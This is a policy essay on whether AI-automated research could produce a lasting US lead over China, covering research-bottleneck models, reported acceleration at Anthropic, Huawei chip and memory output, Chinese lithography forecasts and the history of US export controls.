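The lag is eight months in every row. If software had doubled every year, that lag would have kept the ratio constant at 1.6, and only the absolute difference would have grown. With acceleration the ratio grows too, so the same lag that once meant slightly worse models later means far worse ones. Mathematically, this curve reaches infinity in month 48, so real progress must fall below it before then.

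The follower stays only eight months behind if it can do research as fast as the leader did. But China has about a seventh of the American stock of compute, so once AI does the research, it has about a seventh of the research effort. Suppose seven times the effort makes discoveries come only 2.6 times as fast, because parallel researchers get in each other's way. Even if both countries started level, the follower would need 32 months for its first doubling, 20 months longer than the leader, and would reach four times its starting level 35 months after the leader did. The lag would then grow over time, as the strong version of the claim about a lasting hierarchy requires.

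This calculation assumes that the follower must discover everything for itself. In practice it would learn some methods from the leader, as Chinese developers do now, so the lag would grow more slowly or not at all.

### Are experiments the bottleneck?

An automated researcher might propose a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work usually means training models. Beyond some point, adding more automated researchers would only increase the number of experiments waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware.

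Economists model the problem with a formula that combines research labour *L* and experiment compute *E*:

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily labour and experiment compute can replace each other. The table shows how much total research effort grows if AI multiplies labour while experiment compute stays the same.

| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible gain |
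|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 times | 270 times | no limit |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| Less well (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Badly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

A modest speed-up is little evidence of which row is right, because the rows still have similar values at ten times the labour. The values diverge only later, when a lead would either become permanent or not. The table also assumes that labour and compute matter equally at the start. If compute is already the scarcer input, the limits in the last two rows are lower.

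In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two looked like substitutes when they counted all research compute alike, but like complements when they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which means a realistic experiment needs more compute. Whitfill and Wu later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

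Other evidence is just as divided. Half of the published innovations that Barnett catalogued needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which suggests that small experiments can produce many advances. But the hardware used for a typical innovation grew 2.1-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold, so researchers were choosing to spend more on each innovation. Forethought answers a similar objection about data by pointing out that software progress consists of getting the same capability from less compute and less data. If so, automated research should reduce the compute its own experiments need, at least for models of a given ability.

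The most discouraging case for a country with few chips is in an appendix by Cunningham and colleagues. They consider an extreme world in which better algorithms can raise capability only up to a limit proportional to the square of the compute available for training. A leader with seven times the chips would have a limit 49 times higher, and the follower could not get past its own limit with better software. They use the case to show how standard estimates could go wrong, not as a forecast.

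How easily AI researchers can substitute for experiments (ρ) affects the pace of progress more than the gap between countries. AI researchers and experiments both run on chips, so a country with seven times the compute can have seven times as much of each, and seven times the total research effort, regardless of ρ. China's human researchers can narrow that gap while people still do much of the work. But if experiments are the bottleneck, those researchers cannot make up for missing chips. In that case, denying China compute slows its research without setting off an intelligence explosion in the United States.

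### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

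METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most here.

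METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. More productive researchers make experiments more valuable, so Anthropic would have bought more compute to run them, and that compute explains part of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's argument concerns all research compute, which is much larger. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends on buying chips, so a country that cannot buy them would have trouble reproducing it, and the leader's acceleration would fade if it stopped buying them.

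A doubling of overall progress probably requires individual researchers to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because capability comes from both algorithms and training compute, algorithms alone must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

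Such self-reports have a poor reputation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even the earlier fourfold figure very unlikely if it meant AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a less subjective measure, the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

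Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Fast progress appeals to investors, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks early. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

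In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four models in the previous seven weeks, and Kavukcuoglu had a reason to make them sound impressive. The October report deserves more weight because it relied on measurements, but neither account rules out an acceleration that began at one company before the others.

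None of this evidence comes from China. Suppose American progress doubles in speed while Chinese progress continues at the old pace, starting eight months behind. After a year, the best Chinese model would match an American one from ten months earlier, so a tester would report that the lag had grown by only two months. But at its old pace, China would need 20 months to reach the level American models had already reached. Most published measures are backward-looking in this way, so they would be slow to reveal a runaway lead.

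### What it would mean for chip policy

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that decisions about chip exports depend heavily on how near superintelligence is. If AI is accelerating towards it, they expect the technology to be hard to imitate quickly, and they want controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". Sullivan was national security adviser to President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls, so he is also defending its record.

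Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) grants that if American companies were about to reach superintelligence, delaying China by a few years might have secured a permanent advantage. But it rejects that premise and argues that, otherwise, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of a huge market. The plateau in AI progress it relied on never came, so by its own logic Brookings should now take the case for strict controls more seriously.

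Sullivan and Feldman's case requires more than fast progress. The loop must also favour whoever has more chips, which it probably does, and the results must stay out of rivals' reach, which is less certain. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 assume that the American lead will still be reversible until then, which is more cautious than talk of a hundred-year dynasty.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from Forethought, distinguishes the feedback loops that could speed up AI progress by what AI improves. If AI improves only software, progress can happen inside a few data centres, and power would probably end up with one country or company. If AI also has to design better chips and build the factories that make them, many countries and industries would take part, so power would be more widely spread. An explosion driven by software alone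 would therefore favour today's leader in compute most, but it is also the type that depends on experiments not being a bottleneck.

Forethought has also considered whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If AI raised its growth to 30% a year while everyone else stayed at 3%, it would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years. But if the others reached 30% growth just two years later, the American share would settle at about 35%. To outgrow the world, a country would have to either prevent others from matching its growth rate for a long time or keep accelerating its own growth indefinitely. Even then, factories and power stations would take time to build, regardless of how good the software was.

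### How a runaway lead could end

Theft is the fastest way to close a gap. A follower that copies the leader's model files gets the results of months of automated research in a day, including a model that can do more of it. But it does not get the leader's chips. Suppose a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute steals the leader's model in month 36 of the table above. Eight months later, the follower's software would be twice as good as the stolen model, and the leader's would be about 14 times as good. To keep up, the follower would have to keep stealing, which would be harder once the leader knew about the first theft.

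Legal imitation has worked well for Chinese developers so far, partly because American companies sell access to most of their best models. A company whose models speed up its own research has a reason to delay releasing them. Until then, rivals could not distil them or learn much from their behaviour. But the delay would also reduce the revenue the company needs to buy chips.

Sharing ideas between laboratories could also determine whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare how much each improvement helps produce further ones with how much harder progress becomes. Gains compound if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below. In the simplest version of the model, buying chips speeds up research but does not change this number. Two laboratories that each have a number of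 0.7 would not accelerate alone, but if each also passed on gains worth 0.4 to the other, they would reach 1.1 together and accelerate. A country with several leading laboratories that share ideas therefore has an advantage that chip counts do not measure. If those laboratories became more secretive to keep ideas from China, they could stop their own acceleration.

Burtsev also finds that the time it takes to train and test a new model limits how quickly gains can compound, because an improvement helps research only once a new model contains it. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement and the cycle takes six months, an extra gain doubles about every ten months at best, however much compute the leader has, and the leader can speed this up only by shortening the cycle.

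As a research approach nears its limits, the reproduction number falls back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% of its potential, which can become at most twice as fast. If all progress in the earlier table stopped at a ceiling in month 44, the follower would reach the same ceiling in month 52, and the leader's 14-fold advantage would disappear in eight months. A follower with a seventh of the compute that discovered everything for itself would need about six more years. A ceiling therefore makes an otherwise permanent lead temporary, unless the leader uses the time to do something irreversible.

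Leaders may also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute, partly to help outsiders judge that pace. If the leader alone paused for six months, a follower eight months behind would end the pause two months behind. If both worked at half speed, the ratio between them would follow the same path at half the speed, and the follower would take 16 months instead of eight to reach the leader's current position. A country that is behind therefore gains most from a pause that binds only the leader, while the leader has reason to insist that both slow down.

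Local politics may slow the leader anyway. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations would hardly matter if AI could improve itself on existing chips, but if progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, each one delays the next round of research.

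## When could China make enough AI chips of its own?

Self-sufficiency in AI chips can mean meeting most domestic purchases with domestic chips, or matching the leader's total output of compute. China is close to dominating its home market, where Chinese companies may soon supply 90% of the AI chips sold. But it is a long way from matching American output. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

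### The home market

The 90% forecast comes from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. In June 2026, TrendForce had expected nearly 80%, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. That forecast included about 56% from chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and 23% from chips internet companies design for themselves. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and expected 8% in 2026. TrendForce's figure for 2025 was 55%, so even recent market shares are uncertain.

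A country's chipmakers can gain share of their home market simply because imports fall. TrendForce counted about 4 million AI chips going to Chinese buyers in 2025, of which Chinese companies made 1.64 million, or 41%. The firm expects Chinese shipments of high-end chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If all Chinese shipments grew by 83%, they would reach 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, the Chinese-made share would have more than doubled, but buyers would get only about 3.3 million chips, a sixth fewer than in 2025.

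Demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds supply. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre.

### Where Huawei gets its memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the processing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia will therefore make about four times as many chips, each between six and seven times as powerful on average, for about 26 times as much total processing power.

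This comparison covers only Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, which would put the national total at 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's output. But Google and other American companies also design AI chips, so the gap between the countries is probably at least as large as the gap between the companies.

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the American restrictions of December 2024 took full effect. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and full enforcement, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI, which estimated Huawei's output by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support, expects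 Huawei to use up what remains of the stockpile in 2026.

| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative. Without the stockpile, smuggling and the slower memory, Huawei could make only the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, which amount to about 120,000 H100e, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

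Huawei designed the 950PR around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data, so a chip with slower memory can do it fairly well. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers.

### Why China's chips are less powerful

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines, which lets a chipmaker fit more transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculations) into the same area. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, focus the light more sharply through a layer of water.

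Chipmakers can get finer detail from a DUV machine through multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and creates another chance of misalignment. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, uses multipatterning to fit 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

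Huawei could make up for lower density with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall at random, the share of pieces without one, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the average number of flaws per square millimetre and *A* is the area. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. The table applies the same flaw rate to larger pieces.

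| Piece of silicon | Area | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| One of the two main pieces in an Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| One of the two main pieces in an Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Close to the largest piece a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei would get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer by moving from the 910C to the smaller 950. But the 950 is less powerful by the American government's usual measure. McGuire took this as a possible sign that China was struggling to make advanced AI chips, and the yield calculation suggests that low yields are the reason. An essay from the Asia Society, an American institute, estimates that SMIC's yields on its newest process are about a third of TSMC's and that its costs are 40–50% higher.

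### From scarce memory to weak chips

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that it will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to calculate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The table shows Nvidia's advantage.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
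|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute, on Chinese HBM alone | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028 Huawei would have far more memory than it has now, but its chips would deliver much less computing power per gigabyte than Nvidia's. Its output would equal just under 1 million H100s, about 1% of Nvidia's. This excludes chips without HBM, which make up half of this year's production. If Huawei also made 750,000 of those in 2028, each twice as powerful as today's, its share would still be under 2%. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers, at 3.2%.

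Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100e a year, nearly equal to the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. But that is less than Nvidia alone will make in 2026, so even in this scenario Huawei's annual output would be more than four years behind Nvidia's.

Huawei hopes to get around the limits of its chipmaking machines by stacking one layer of transistors on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small, give off little heat and sell in the tens of millions. The first such chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than its predecessor.

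Stacking large AI chips is harder because both layers must work. At the flaw rate in the earlier table, about half of two-layer stacks made from phone chips would work, compared with less than 2% of those made from 800 mm² pieces. Testing each piece before bonding could avoid some of this waste, but bonding can fail too. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship one in 2028, with about twice as many transistors in each layer.

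### Huawei's plans and other forecasts

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward its AI chip launches. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The training version will come three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Launching earlier gives Huawei a better chip sooner but does not increase its supply of HBM.

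Huawei also links large numbers of chips so that they work as one machine. Its largest tightly linked system will soon have 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. A Morgan Stanley analyst thinks such engineering is narrowing the effective gap. However, Huawei's chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps traffic between nearby chips. These systems also need so many chips that Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill only about 180 of them.

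| Forecast | What it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Fewer than 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 | No more foreign HBM |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, about 1% of Nvidia's compute by then | Steady growth from the highest public estimates |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, about 2% of Nvidia's compute by then | Twice the median output |
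| TrendForce, August 2026 | Chinese chips take 90% of China's market | Beijing keeps favouring domestic chips |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Huawei makes about 1% of Nvidia's compute in 2028 | Only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, optimistic case | Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e in 2030 | 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers |
| Huawei, September 2026 | New AI chips in 2027 | The company meets its own schedule |

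Forecasters have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would ship. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Huawei shipped about 800,000, almost exactly what Patel and colleagues predicted. The official figure was closer to what China could make on its own, because many of the chips Huawei shipped contained silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

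Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 was less accurate. They expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's current figure of 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei later got around the HBM shortage by using it in half of its chips.

Predictions that Chinese chips would soon match American ones have been no more accurate. In 2025 Epoch AI thought China could reach parity in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation, though it warned that export controls might prevent this. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, half that of Nvidia's B300 and less than a fifth that of Rubin. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, cited analysts who expected the 910C to match the H100's performance. DeepSeek's researchers found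 that it delivered about 60% of the H100's performance.

### When could China build an EUV machine?

China has a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which scientists built in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all commercial EUV machines, helped build it, and some of its parts came from old ASML equipment. It can generate EUV light but had not made a working chip as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants working chips by 2028, but that people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

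A country may be able to make a working chip years before it can make millions of them. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will support large-scale commercial production. China's 2025 EUV prototype resembles machines that ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial production with ASML's EUV machines on its 5-nanometre process in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. If China takes as long, it will reach large-scale commercial production between 2037 and 2039. A second calculation, which starts from when each industry began serious work on EUV, gives 2038 to 2044.

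One company's history is weak evidence, and China will probably move at a different pace. Chinese engineers already know which design works, so they can skip ASML's dead ends. They also have generous state funding and can use AI for simulation and programming, which may help more than AI Futures Project could assume in June 2026. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than ASML's partners and customers did, such as Zeiss, which already led the world in optics, and TSMC, which could test ASML's machines in advanced factories.

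The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about China's DUV machines than its EUV machines. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that China plans to make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. At 20 a year, China would need nine years to make as many DUV machines as the roughly 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024.

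| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China catches up in lithography | 10 to 15 years behind |
| Chinese government target, reported in 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines, and EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use | by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale chipmaking with Chinese machines | mid-2030s for DUV, late 2030s for EUV |
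| UBS, September 2026 | Machines in high-volume production | 2028 to 2031 for DUV, EUV unlikely before 2036 |
| Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, October 2026 | A commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 |

These dates conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. ASML had EUV machines by 2006 but none ready for commercial use until 2019, so Patel and AI Futures Project could both be right. Langdao Silex is promising only the light source, and its prototype produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A dim source takes longer to print each wafer, so a machine could print perfect circuits and still be too slow for a factory.

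Such announcements also serve political purposes. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said Beijing may be trying to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). State-funded projects also need to show results. Claims made in 2025 that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026 remain unconfirmed.

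To overtake the United States in compute soon after 2030, China would probably need EUV machines several years earlier than most of these forecasters expect. Without them, it could overtake the United States by then only if stacking worked far better than Huawei's schedule suggests, or if American production faltered.

### Can developers train models on Chinese chips?

Developers need chips that can train models as well as run them, and training has been the weak point of Chinese hardware. Chinese developers used Western chips to train over 90% of their 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 in Epoch AI's database. DeepSeek later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

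In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) tested that four-to-one ratio against engineering estimates. The ratio is reasonable for running models, where one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five Huawei chips. For training frontier models, it is eight or ten to one, so the 16,000 chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's.

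Training requires more arithmetic than serving customers, and thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Some later stages of training are easier. In reinforcement learning, a model mostly generates answers for a grader to score, and separate groups of chips can do this independently. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could probably serve its customers and do much of this later training. Reuters reported that Huawei chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, but there is no good evidence that they did the expensive first stage.

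The food-delivery company Meituan provides the best evidence that Chinese chips can handle that stage. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

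Cunningham estimates that this took about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version. That would be impressive on so many chips, but outsiders cannot check the claim. The finished model is competent but well below the frontier.

Training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days to do this, or 33 to 146 days depending on failures and efficiency, while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. At the 49-day rate, 100,000 Ascends could do 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that.

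China could train a model near the frontier entirely on its own chips, but that would use a large part of its supply. Cunningham thinks a K3-scale project would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year, because the final training run may take only a fifth of a project's computing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and DeepSeek's planned data centre would take half of those just to run models. Leading Chinese laboratories still train mainly on Nvidia chips. They would probably switch to Huawei's chips faster if its software improved, and developers will find the software's faults sooner if more of them use it.

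### Has denial sped up China's chip industry?

Like CSIS, ITIF holds that the controls have sped up Beijing's efforts. It argued in 2025 that they gave Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers and a larger market in which to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, said around the same time that China was "right behind us".

The Asia Society's essay argues that China has sought self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so the controls of October 2022 did not create this ambition. It also argues that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse hardware at a critical time. Paul Triolo, another of the Asia Society's experts, favours looser controls.

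ITIF's own figures support part of this reply. China set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Funding growth therefore sped up somewhat after the controls began, but the effort was already large. The latest increase might also reflect worldwide enthusiasm for AI.

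Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, even though President Trump had decided to allow sales of its H200, and Beijing was pressing companies to buy domestic chips. This is partial evidence that a lack of American chips was not the main reason for buying Chinese ones. But earlier controls may have convinced Chinese officials that American supplies were unreliable. If so, the controls did speed up the switch to Chinese chips, and relaxing them now would not reverse that.

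Denial has raised Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market, but it has also cut the number of chips they can make. Patel and colleagues, who favour strict controls, calculated that if China had enough HBM to match its other chipmaking capacity, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's expected output instead of less than 4%. ITIF itself supports controls on chipmaking equipment, because it considers equipment much easier to control than chips.

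Even equipment controls help some Chinese companies, because they give domestic toolmakers customers who would otherwise buy foreign machines. Before 2022, about half of the equipment at YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, came from American suppliers, and the company is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools. The same may happen in lithography. Chinese chipmakers avoided domestic machines while they could buy better ones from ASML, so Chinese toolmakers didn't get the factory testing they needed. The controls have therefore probably brought forward the date of a Chinese EUV machine. But if AI Futures Project is right about that date, China won't start EUV production until nearly two decades after the Dutch government blocked SMIC's order in 2019.

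## How long will the denial itself hold?

China may need more than a decade to build commercial EUV machines, but the American government can change its chip rules in a day. It has made at least eleven major changes since October 2022. Throughout, it has kept the ban on selling China the very best chips, but it has changed the terms on which China can get slightly older ones.

### Eleven changes in four years

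The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips that had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at only 400 and 300 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the 2023 revision replaced the data-speed test, which was too easy to get around, with a test of performance per unit of chip area.

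| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast, well-connected chips and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 restricted, 43 more countries covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | HBM and more equipment restricted, 140 organisations blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets worldwide tiers | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 needs a licence | Tighter |
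| May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce the tiers | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Looser |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Rented compute and five more countries covered | Tighter |

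The Biden administration made the first four changes, all of which tightened the controls. The Trump administration has made seven in 19 months, four of which loosened them. Morrison Foerster still sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That is right for memory and chipmaking equipment, since none of the four loosenings restored sales of high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced machines. The rules on finished chips are much less stable. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so a Chinese company starting one now cannot know which American chips it will be able to buy when it is finished. This uncertainty favours domestic chips even when the rules are loose.

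### What the H200 decision was worth

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to export H200s to China. But an exporter may send China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff when they enter.

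*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures how US export rules affected the best chip that China could legally buy. Nvidia's B300, the top chip on sale in the United States in 2025, has 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200, the same gap as under the original 2022 rule. The H20 was slower than American chips from 2020, while the H200 was overtaken only in 2024.

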